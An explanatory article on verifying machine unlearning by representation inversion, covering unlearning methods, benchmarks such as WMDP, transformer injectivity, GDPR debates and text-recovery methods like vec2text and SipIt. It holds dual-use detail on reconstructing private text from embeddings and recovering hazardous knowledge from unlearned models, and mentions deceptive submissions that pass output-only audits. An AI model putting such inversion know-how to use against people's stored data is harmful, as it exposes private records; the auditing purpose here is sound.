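# Using representation inversion to verify machine unlearning and information removal

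## Background: machine unlearning, hidden activations and inversion

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer influences it. Representation inversion means working backwards from the numbers a model computes internally to the text, image or fact behind them. An auditor can use inversion to check unlearning. If someone can still reconstruct the supposedly deleted material from the model, the deletion may have failed. The strength of this evidence depends on what was reconstructed and on whether a model never trained on the material would have yielded the same thing.

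### A deletion request

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants, who may withdraw at any time. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on these records. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them received from the Biobank, saying that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Researchers can easily delete rows from a file, but this doesn't change the weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) of a classifier already trained on those rows. Ginart and colleagues note that some legal scholars think continued use of such a model could be unlawful under certain readings of European data protection law.

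Suppose a model that diagnoses a disease was trained on data from *n* patients, one of whom withdraws. Ideally, unlearning produces a model that looks as if it had been trained only on the other *n* − 1. The withdrawn patient's data form the forget set, D_f, and everything else in the training data D forms the retain set, D_r. The original model is trained on all of D. The unlearned model is what the provider delivers after the removal procedure. The retrained reference is trained from scratch on D_r alone, so it shows how a model trained without the patient's data would behave.

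Training involves chance (random starting weights, for instance), so the same data produce a somewhat different model on every run. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model to come from the same probability distribution as models freshly trained on D_r. Full retraining meets this standard by definition, but it takes as much compute as training from scratch. SISA, another exact method, takes less. It splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the sub-model whose shard held it.

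Approximate unlearning settles for closeness. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, give a formal version. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell which procedure produced the model. Proofs of this kind often assume a convex loss function, which deep networks do not have, and many approximate methods come with no proof at all. They aim for a model that behaves like the retrained reference, and somebody then has to check whether it does.

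Comparing a model's weights with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data cannot establish whether unlearning worked. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, cite a theoretical result that training on two non-overlapping datasets can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Retraining without the forgotten data can also produce very different weights if the training settings change slightly.

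### What lies inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. In a language model, a prompt takes roughly this path:

text → tokens (words or pieces of words) → one vector per token → layer 1 → layer 2 → … → last layer → a probability for every possible next token

Each layer takes the vectors from the layer before it and computes new ones. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations, or hidden states. A user sees only the model's final output. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The word can also mean a single vector that summarises a whole sentence, document or photograph, such as those that search systems store and compare.

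The simplest tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. It computes W·h + b, where h is the activation and the auditor has fitted W and b on examples with known labels. The network stays frozen. The result is one score per label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. A probe can only choose from a fixed set of labels, and it can detect only what a weighted sum can separate. A decoder, or inverter, is a model or search procedure that goes further by turning activations back into text, images or answers.

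Inversion covers three different tasks. Input recovery reconstructs the input the model has just received. Answer recovery extracts a fact that was not in the input and so must have come from the weights. For example, the prompt names an author and the decoder produces the author's birthplace. Record recovery reconstructs a training example from the weights, the change in the weights, or gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the weights.

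### How the main unlearning methods work

Training normally lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates continue at full strength even after the model has lost the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

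Their alternative, NPO, multiplies each gradient-ascent step by the weight 2p^β / (p^β + q^β), where p is the current model's probability for the forget-set answer, q is the original model's, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as p falls, so the steps become small once the answer is unlikely. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that comparing with the original model spends effort on examples that were easy to forget anyway. Their SimNPO drops q and adjusts for answer length instead.

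SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, treats the original model as a fixed teacher. It trains a copy to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) as changing a model's weights so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations on retain-set text stay the same.

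Where an unlearning method applies its loss matters to anyone who plans to inspect the model's hidden activations. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and SCRUB compute their forgetting losses from output probabilities, so those losses don't specify what the intermediate activations should be. RMU's loss does act on intermediate activations, but it pushes them toward a random vector rather than toward the activations of a model that was never trained on the material.

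### Three benchmarks

TOFU consists of synthetic biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers start from a model fine-tuned on all 200 and try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them from other training data, and a retrained reference requires only another fine-tuning run on the remaining authors. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and that reference, so a high value means the test did not detect a difference.

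MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and books. It measures whether the model reproduces the forgotten text verbatim, whether it answers questions about the content, and whether an attacker can detect that the text was in the training data. Fan and colleagues report that, on questions about the forgotten news articles, the original model scored 62.93 and the retrained reference still scored 33.32, presumably because other articles contain some of the same information. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.00, but it also scored 0.00 on the articles it was supposed to keep. An audit therefore needs a scale whose bottom is the retrained reference's score rather than zero.

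*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option multiple-choice questions, written by experts, as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions leave out the most sensitive material. An unlearning method succeeds if accuracy falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on a general exam such as MMLU, which spans many academic subjects, stay about the same. An early form of RMU lowered one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU.

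Li and colleagues also trained four-way linear probes on the activations of their unlearned models at every layer, using half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is decent evidence that the knowledge was not linearly readable from the activations, but a stronger decoder might still recover it.

### Three things that "removed" can mean

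A provider may promise to remove a training record, such as the Biobank patient's row or one news article. The forget set is then definite, and the retrained reference is well defined even when it is too expensive to train.

Removing a body of knowledge is less well defined. Nobody can list every page from which a large language model learned virology, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set may omit records that contributed. Deleting one textbook may achieve nothing if fifty others cover the same material. Choosing a reference also takes judgement, because someone has to decide what a model without the knowledge would look like.

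The third target is an attribute encoded in an embedding. A company might want to keep using vectors that summarise job applications while making it impossible to infer the applicant's gender from them. This doesn't require deleting any training records. The natural baseline is a guess of the applicant's gender made without seeing the vector.

What counts as success also depends on why the data is being removed. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that someone removing a harmful bias wants the highest possible error on the forget set, because the old labels were wrong. Someone protecting a patient's privacy wants the error to be only as high as the retrained reference's, because an unusually high error on one patient reveals that the patient was in the training data.

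### Why outputs are not enough

Auditors commonly begin with accuracy on the forget set, which should fall to the level of the retrained reference. They often add membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so the attacker checks whether the model's confidence or loss on the record is typical of training examples or of other examples. Many versions train auxiliary models to learn the difference. If the attack classifies a deleted record as absent from the training data, the auditor counts the deletion as successful.

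Membership inference can detect too much forgetting as well as too little. On MUSE's privacy measure for news, where the retrained reference model scores 0 by construction, Fan and colleagues report −98.71 for the original model and 108.91 after NPO. The large positive score means that NPO overshot, so the forgotten articles stood out as less familiar to the model than if it had never been trained on them.

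Accuracy and membership inference, however, both rely on the model's final response to a query. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, stress that the provider under audit controls that response, and they built deceptive submissions that passed output-based checks without changing the internal representations. Even when the provider is honest, a method can lower the probability of an answer without removing the material behind it. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that slight fine-tuning can bring the old behaviour back.

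Any update to a model, even one unrelated to the forget set, changes its hidden activations, so a change in the activations is weak evidence of unlearning by itself. Zhou and colleagues compare the shift on forget-set examples with the shift on matched retain-set examples, and count only the excess.

### What an auditor can reach

The available tests depend on access.

| Access | What it makes possible |
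|---|---|
| Outputs | Accuracy on the forget set; many forms of membership inference |
| Hidden activations | Linear probes; decoders for text, images or answers |
| Weights | Gradients; further fine-tuning; reconstruction of records from the weights themselves |
| Original and unlearned models together | Comparison before and after; reconstruction of records from the change |

At any level of access, an auditor also benefits from having the model from both before and after unlearning. Zhou and colleagues assume an auditor who sees both models' activations but not their weights. An auditor who sees only outputs can still compare the two models' answers, as some membership tests do.

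The usual names for these levels of access can mean different things in different papers, so it is safer to name what the auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs, "grey-box" for access that can include activations and embeddings, and "white-box" for access that includes weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for a company that runs somebody else's model and holds its logs and system prompts. Such a company could not run a linear probe, which needs activations.

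An auditor with access to a model's internals must still trust the provider. Zhou and colleagues assume that the software extracts activations faithfully, and from the model the provider actually submitted. White-box access also typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor may therefore have every weight of both models and still be unable to produce the retrained reference.

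## Deciding what a successful reconstruction would show

A reconstruction is evidence against a deletion claim only if the material came from the model's weights. The material could also have come from the prompt or from the examples the auditor used to train the decoder. Input recovery, answer recovery and record recovery rule out different sources, so they support different conclusions.

Suppose a provider has unlearned the biography of a fictitious author, Ines Falk, born in Tromsø. In input recovery, the auditor feeds the whole biography into the unlearned model and reconstructs it from the hidden activations. Because the auditor supplied the text, recovering it shows only that the activations preserve the model's input.

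In answer recovery, the auditor asks where Ines Falk was born, and a decoder reads "Tromsø" from the activations. If the decoder's training examples didn't contain the answer and the decoder didn't just guess it, the answer came from the audited model's weights.

In record recovery, the auditor reconstructs the biography from the model's weights without feeding it in. This is the most direct evidence that a record is still in the model, but the reconstruction has to be specific, because a generic author's biography will partly match many real ones. The auditor must also have worked from the unlearned model alone. Reconstructing the biography from the difference between the original and unlearned weights shows that anyone holding both versions can find out what the provider deleted. This is a privacy leak, but it doesn't prove that unlearning failed, because the same reconstruction could be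 possible after flawless retraining. Similarly, if the auditor computes a fresh gradient on the biography and then recovers the biography from it, the recovered text came from the auditor.

### Why input recovery cannot show memory

A language model's activations almost always identify the prompt, whatever the training data were, so perfectly reconstructing an article from them doesn't show that the model failed to forget it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, a common design in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

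A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write θ for the weights and r(s; θ) for the last-layer activation at the final token of prompt s. Fix a vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, draw the starting weights from any distribution with a density (a Gaussian, say), and train for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, every pair of prompts satisfies

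s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The proof starts from one pair of prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their activations, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The components of a transformer (matrix products, softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU) are real-analytic, which means that each equals a convergent power series near any point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area.

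Nikolaou and colleagues show that h is not zero everywhere by constructing one choice of weights with h(θ) > 0. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off every layer and give those two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. The probability that random starting weights make this pair collide is therefore zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

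Training by gradient descent also has zero probability of moving the weights into a collision. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. A step can flatten a region of possible weights into a set with zero volume only where the determinant of I − η∇²L(θ) is zero. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all the weights are zero, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. The weights therefore still have a density after the step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

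The result already holds at random initialization. Even an untrained network gives every prompt its own activation, so a thorough enough search could recover the prompt from it. The same search would succeed on the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference. If an auditor runs an article targeted for unlearning through the model and recovers it from the resulting activations, the recovery therefore cannot show that the weights still store information about the article.

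Experiments on trained models are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, such as two code snippets that differed by a newline. Their algorithm SipIt, which uses the activations at every position, recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small.

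The theorem doesn't rule out collisions built by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, and its proof doesn't cover non-smooth operations such as rounding. In practice, the effect of rounding depends on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to four bits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations and found no collisions at eight bits but a small number at four.

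Von Strauss also gives a condition under which rounding keeps the activations of a set of prompts distinct. Let m be the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations, and let each activation have d coordinates. Rounding every coordinate to a grid of spacing δ moves an activation by at most √d·δ/2. Two activations can merge only if at least one moves by m/2 or more, so none merge when δ < m/√d.

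Nikolaou and colleagues prove that injectivity survives gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Their paper does not extend the proof to gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, which use other objectives, but the extension is plausible. Von Strauss proves the same persistence for any sequence of updates that never maps a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. Smooth unlearning losses would probably qualify, though each would have to be checked. Von Strauss's proof also excludes gradient clipping, hard limits on the weights and low-precision updates, all of which occur in real training runs.

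Even if an unlearning method did break injectivity, failure to recover the input would not be evidence of forgetting. The article can still be recovered from the retrained reference model's representations, although that model was never trained on it. If the article can't be recovered from the unlearned model, that model differs from the reference, probably because the method damaged how it processes that kind of text.

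### Weights and activations in data protection law

Input recovery does matter for a different promise, to delete a user's conversation on request. A company might erase the text but keep cached activations from it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such a company still holds the user's words, because the activations encode them without loss. They also argue that data protection duties should apply to the activations as they do to the prompt.

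They contrast this with an argument about weights from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI). According to HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a language model stores no personal data within the meaning of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Its example is the invented name Mia Müller, which a tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The fragments identify nobody, and the model holds only numerical relations between them, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü". On this view, a person can demand erasure of a system's inputs and outputs but has no such right over the model itself, so the GDPR would not require unlearning.

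The authority had two replies to researchers who had extracted training data from models. First, a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and checking this requires data that developers rarely release. Second, extraction may take disproportionate effort or break the law, and under EU case law only lawful and proportionate means of identifying someone count.

The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption. It argues that encryption is a one-to-one mapping that a key can reverse, whereas no key restores the training data from the weights. That is a fair description of weights, but the Hamburg argument doesn't carry over to activations, which correspond one-to-one with prompts. Anyone who has the model can search for the prompt that matches a given set of activations.

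The authority reportedly gave up its position on weights in 2025, during a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions on how to apply the GDPR, had already taken a different position in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under that opinion, regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that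 models which memorise personal data can themselves be personal data.

Under the EDPB's approach, evidence from answer recovery and record recovery is legally relevant, and so is the difficulty of obtaining it. A reconstruction that needs the full weights matters more for a model anyone can download than for one its developer keeps on guarded servers.

### Why failure proves less than success

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the initial uncertainty about A, in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains after observing B.

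Suppose that whoever wrote the fictitious biographies drew each author's birthplace at random from four cities. A birthplace S then amounts to two bits. With the auditor's question held fixed, it should have only one path to the decoder's answer Ŝ:

birthplace S → training text → weights θ → activation R → decoder's answer Ŝ

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no step in such a chain can add information about S. So

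I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ I(S; θ).

A successful decoder thus sets a lower bound on the information in the activations, and on the information in the weights. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts an error rate into a bound of this kind. For k equally likely answers and an error rate e,

I(S; R) ≥ log₂ k − H₂(e) − e·log₂(k − 1),

where H₂(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). If a decoder names the right city 80% of the time, at least 0.96 of the two bits are present. If it is right 25% of the time, which is chance, the lower bound is zero. Mutual information can never be negative, so the auditor knew that much before running the test.

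A weak decoder can miss a label even when the activation completely determines it. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the removed label is their product. A linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, while a decoder that multiplies the numbers is always right. Similarly, RMU had passed the linear probes of Li and colleagues, but Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained decoders that generate free text and recovered hazardous content from the activations of an RMU model.

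Estimating mutual information directly runs into the same limit. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by training small networks to maximise InfoNCE, a score that cannot exceed the true value. The best possible networks would reach that value, but the ones trained in practice may fall short. A low estimate can therefore mean either that little information is present or that the training went badly.

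A model's own output layer is also only one of many possible decoders. It computes the token scores WR + b, and softmax turns them into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. If there is a direction v in activation space for which every entry of Wv is the same, moving the activation along v changes all the scores equally and leaves the output unchanged. The model could then encode a birthplace along v without any output test detecting it.

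Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. If the entries of Wv are within ε of a common value, the information about S in the output is at most ε² times the variance of μ_S, the average position along v for each answer. The information about S in the activation has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. The theorem assumes that the activation contains random noise independent of the prompt, which an ordinary forward pass does not have. It is best read as showing that output tests can miss information that remains in the activations, and experiments have to establish how often this happens.

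The data-processing argument fails if the decoder can get the birthplace from anything other than the activation. A decoder trained on the question about Ines Falk could store "Tromsø" in its own weights and use the activation only to recognise the question. By the injectivity theorem, even an untrained network's activations contain enough information to identify the question. The auditor must therefore test on facts that were absent from the decoder's training data and that nobody could infer from it. With real facts, the question itself can also contain clues, since a Norwegian-sounding name makes a Norwegian birthplace more likely. The retrained reference shows how much can be recovered from such clues.

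An upper bound on I(S; θ) has to come from knowing how the weights were produced. If a provider retrained without the biographies, the weights do not depend on the randomly drawn birthplaces, so I(S; θ) is zero and no decoder can beat chance on average. But a decoder that performs at chance does not establish that I(S; θ) is zero.

### The residual score

Jeon and colleagues illustrate why raw recovery rates mislead. They took image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes through various methods. They then replaced each classifier's final layer and trained only the new layer on 2% of the original data. The classifiers from several of these methods then recognised more than 82% of test images from the forgotten class. The retrained reference reached up to 41%, even though its earlier layers had never been trained on that class. The small training sample included some images of the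 class, and features learned from the other nine classes helped in recognising it.

The residual score subtracts what the reference yields anyway. Let R now stand for a recovery rate, measured in the same way on each model:

residual score = (R_unlearned − R_reference) / (R_original − R_reference)

Suppose a decoder recovers 44% of the answers from the unlearned model, 20% from the retrained reference and 80% from the original model. The score is (44 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.4, so 40% of the advantage from training on the forget set remains. The same score could come from a few untouched facts or from many weakened ones, so it does not mean that 40% of the facts are intact. The score also depends heavily on the reference. If the decoder had recovered 40% of the answers from the reference instead of 20%, the same unlearned model would score only 0.1.

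A negative score means that the unlearned model has a lower recovery rate than the reference, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. Their Information Difference Index has the same form but replaces recovery rates with mutual information, summed over layers, about whether an image belongs to the forget set.

They show what the index adds with a deliberately superficial method that retrains only a classifier's last layer to stop predicting the forgotten class. This method did better than five published methods on a membership-inference test, but its index is exactly 1 because every earlier layer was unchanged. SCRUB, a published method, scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10, a small ten-class image dataset, and 0.52 on the much larger ImageNet, so a good score on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to the score on another.

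The residual score is undefined for exact input recovery, because all three models have a 100% recovery rate and the formula becomes 0/0. It is also unstable whenever the original model barely outperforms the reference. If their rates are 24% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the unlearned model's rate shifts the score by 0.25. Later thresholds and significance tests have to allow for this.

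The score also does not bound the remaining information, because each recovery rate measures only what one decoder extracted. A better decoder might raise the three rates by different amounts. The comparison is fair only if the auditor trains a separate decoder for each model with the same procedure and effort.

Without a retrained reference model, the score has no zero point. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference, but a score of zero then means only that the tested model is as good as that one. The main results of Reisizadeh and colleagues include the original model but no retrained reference. They show that forgotten content can be recovered, but not how much of it could also be recovered from a model never trained on the forget set.

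### Matching the test to the claim

| What the provider claims | Test that bears on it | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer contains a training record | Record recovery from the unlearned model alone; answer recovery for facts found only in that record | Retrained reference |
| The model no longer has a body of knowledge | Answer recovery on facts absent from the decoder's training | A model without that knowledge, which someone has to choose |
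| An embedding does not reveal an attribute, such as gender | Predicting the attribute from the embedding, with a linear probe and with stronger decoders | A guess made without the embedding |
| The company has deleted a user's prompts | Input recovery from any activations it still stores | The original prompts |
| The deletion does not expose the deleted record | Record recovery from the change in weights | A guess made without access to either model |
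| The model is anonymous under the EDPB's approach | Record recovery and queries, by means someone is reasonably likely to use | The actual personal data, allowing for chance matches |

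## Recovering input text from embeddings and hidden states

Input recovery tests whether deleted text can be recovered from stored vectors. Suppose a hospital deletes a patient's notes but keeps its search index, which holds one embedding per note. If an auditor can turn those embeddings back into sentences, the hospital still has the notes in another form.

An auditor who has a copy of the notes can run it through the same encoder (the model that turns text into embeddings) and check whether the resulting vector is in the index, so they don't need inversion. Inversion is useful when nobody outside the hospital has the text, or when the hospital argues that its vectors reveal nothing about patients.

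The difficulty of recovering text depends on how many vectors the auditor has. Inverting the single vector that a search index stores for a passage often gives text that is close to the original but not exact. An auditor who has a language model's vectors for every token can recover the text exactly.

### Training a decoder

An auditor can train a network to reconstruct text from its embedding. The auditor gathers a large collection of ordinary texts, computes the embedding φ(x) of each text x, and trains a language model to maximise p(x | φ(x)), the probability of the text given its embedding. The auditor must be able to query the encoder but doesn't need its weights.

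GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), a 2023 method, uses GPT-2, a small language model, as its decoder. According to *ctELM* (2026), it converts the passage's embedding into a vector that replaces GPT-2's first token, and GPT-2 then writes the text that follows. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) instead expand the embedding into 16 token-sized vectors and feed them to T5, a model that reads one sequence and writes another.

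On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the T5 decoder had a token F1 of 67 out of 100, and a GPT-2 decoder had 47. Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share, regardless of order. Neither decoder recovered any passage exactly.

### Correcting the guess

The auditor can check a guess by embedding it and seeing how far it lands from the target. Vec2text, the method that Morris and colleagues built on their decoder, uses this check to improve the guess:

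1. The decoder writes a first guess from the target embedding e.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, giving ê.
3. A second trained network, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

Morris and colleagues ran the first decoder over the training texts and trained the corrector to turn the decoder's guesses into the originals. Vec2text can also keep b guesses at once. It writes b corrections for each guess, then keeps the b of these b² results whose embeddings are closest to e.

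After one round of correction, vec2text recovered none of the 32-token passages exactly. It recovered 40.6% after 50 rounds, and 92.0% when it also kept several guesses. It did much worse on longer texts, recovering only 8.0% exactly on web passages of about 81 tokens embedded with an OpenAI model.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the released models and largely confirmed these results, with 94.0% exact recovery on the 32-token Wikipedia passages. They also found that a decoder works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The released decoder for the OpenAI encoder, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% with an unreleased decoder trained for that length. An auditor using a decoder trained on longer texts could therefore wrongly conclude that short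 texts are safe.

More recent encoders can also be inverted. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on two commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. The health prompts often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to reconstruct.

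### Methods that need less data

Vec2text needs millions of text–embedding pairs and a new round of training for every encoder. Later methods reduce one or both of these costs. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare several of them by what they require:

| Method | What the auditor trains | Queries to the target encoder | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEIA (2023) | A decoder | To collect training pairs | Texts similar to the targets |
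| Vec2text (2023) | A decoder and a corrector | To collect training pairs, and in every round of correction | Millions of pairs |
| TEIA (2024) | A substitute for the encoder, and a decoder | None | A small set of leaked pairs |
| ALGEN (2025) | A decoder for the auditor's own encoder, and a linear map | To collect pairs for the map | About 1,000 pairs |
| ZSinvert (2025) | Nothing | Throughout the search | The target embedding |
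| Zero2Text (2026) | A linear map, refitted during the search | Throughout the search | The target embedding |

With ALGEN, an auditor trains a decoder once to reconstruct text from their own encoder's embeddings. To attack a different encoder, they embed about 1,000 texts with both encoders and fit a matrix that maps the target encoder's embeddings to their own encoder's. The same decoder can then reconstruct text from the mapped embeddings.

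ZSinvert recovers text from an embedding without training a decoder. A general-purpose language model generates candidate texts, and the search keeps those whose embeddings have high cosine similarity to the target embedding. The language model then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the best candidates.

Zero2Text combines these two ideas. As Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, describe it, a language model proposes possible next tokens, and a local encoder embeds each resulting text. The method sends only some of the candidates to the target encoder. From their true embeddings it fits a matrix W that converts local vectors into target ones, and it uses W to estimate the embeddings of the rest. It then gives each candidate the score

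Z(language-model score) + c · Z(cosine similarity to the target),

where Z puts the two quantities on a common scale and c measures how accurate W has been so far. The search keeps the best-scoring texts, extends each by a token and refits W as it goes.

In a test on web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Kim and colleagues scored reconstructions by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Zero2Text scored 25.6 out of 100, ALGEN 13.7 and vec2text 8.3. However, they trained vec2text and ALGEN on only 1,000 texts, from a different source than the test passages. This fairly represents an outsider with little data, but an auditor who can query the encoder freely should train vec2text in full. Zero2Text also left much of the wording unrecovered.

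In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) aims to avoid repeated calls to the target encoder. Xiao uses the target embedding to guide a masked diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills the tokens in over several steps.

### Searching with gradients

An auditor who has the model's weights and its hidden state at every position can recover the text from left to right. In a decoder-only model, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so once the auditor knows the earlier tokens, only token t is left to find.

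Gradients show how to change a vector so that the model's state moves closer to the observed one. Tokens are discrete, though, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, get around this by searching over ordinary vectors and choosing a token only at the end. For each position, their method does the following:

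1. Start with a placeholder vector where the unknown token's embedding would go.
2. Run the model on the tokens recovered so far plus the placeholder, and compute the mean squared difference between the resulting state and the observed one.
3. Adjust the placeholder by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Stop when it falls below 0.0001 or after K steps.
4. Take the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the placeholder and run each through the model, nearest first. Accept the first one that reproduces the observed state.
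5. If none does, accept the nearest token anyway, and move to the next position.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested this on GPT-2 Small with 10-token prompts from C4, a collection of web text. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with K = 1,000 and C = 2,000, and 97.5% with K = 2,000 and C = 10,000. They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In another test with C fixed at 2,000, raising K to 2,000 gave about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for much of the gain. The setting that used the least compute, with K = 600 and C = 100, recovered 35% of the C4 prompts and only 10% of prompts from Wikipedia.

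Most of the failures involved common words. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, as GPT-2's word-initial tokens do, and the most frequent errors included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These tokens have many close neighbours in GPT-2's embedding space, so a slightly misplaced placeholder leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms have fewer close neighbours, and the method recovered them almost perfectly, which helps an auditor looking for personal data.

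A wrong token also spoils everything after it, because the model then computes each later state from the wrong prefix.

### Testing one token at a time

SipIt, the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, tests actual tokens at each position. It appends a candidate token to the prefix recovered so far, runs the model and compares the new hidden state with the observed one. If they match, it accepts the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it tries another token. The injectivity theorem implies that, with probability one, only the true token will match.

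Take a model whose whole vocabulary is "rain", "stops" and "play", and whose states have two coordinates. Somebody typed "rain stops play", and the auditor has the three states it produced. The numbers here are invented:

| Tokens known so far | State if next is "rain" | State if next is "stops" | State if next is "play" | Observed state | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.1) | rain |
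| rain | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.9) | stops |
| rain stops | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.8) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | play |

The state for "stops" in the second row differs from the one in the first row because it also depends on "rain", so the auditor must recompute the candidates' states at every position.

This search needs at most 3 × 3 = 9 tests, although 27 different three-word texts are possible. In general, a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V tests instead of V^T. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that is about a million tests instead of roughly 10⁹⁴.

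Running the model a million times is still slow, so SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It moves a placeholder vector towards the observed state, as in the previous method, but after every step it tests the nearest untried token and stops as soon as one matches.

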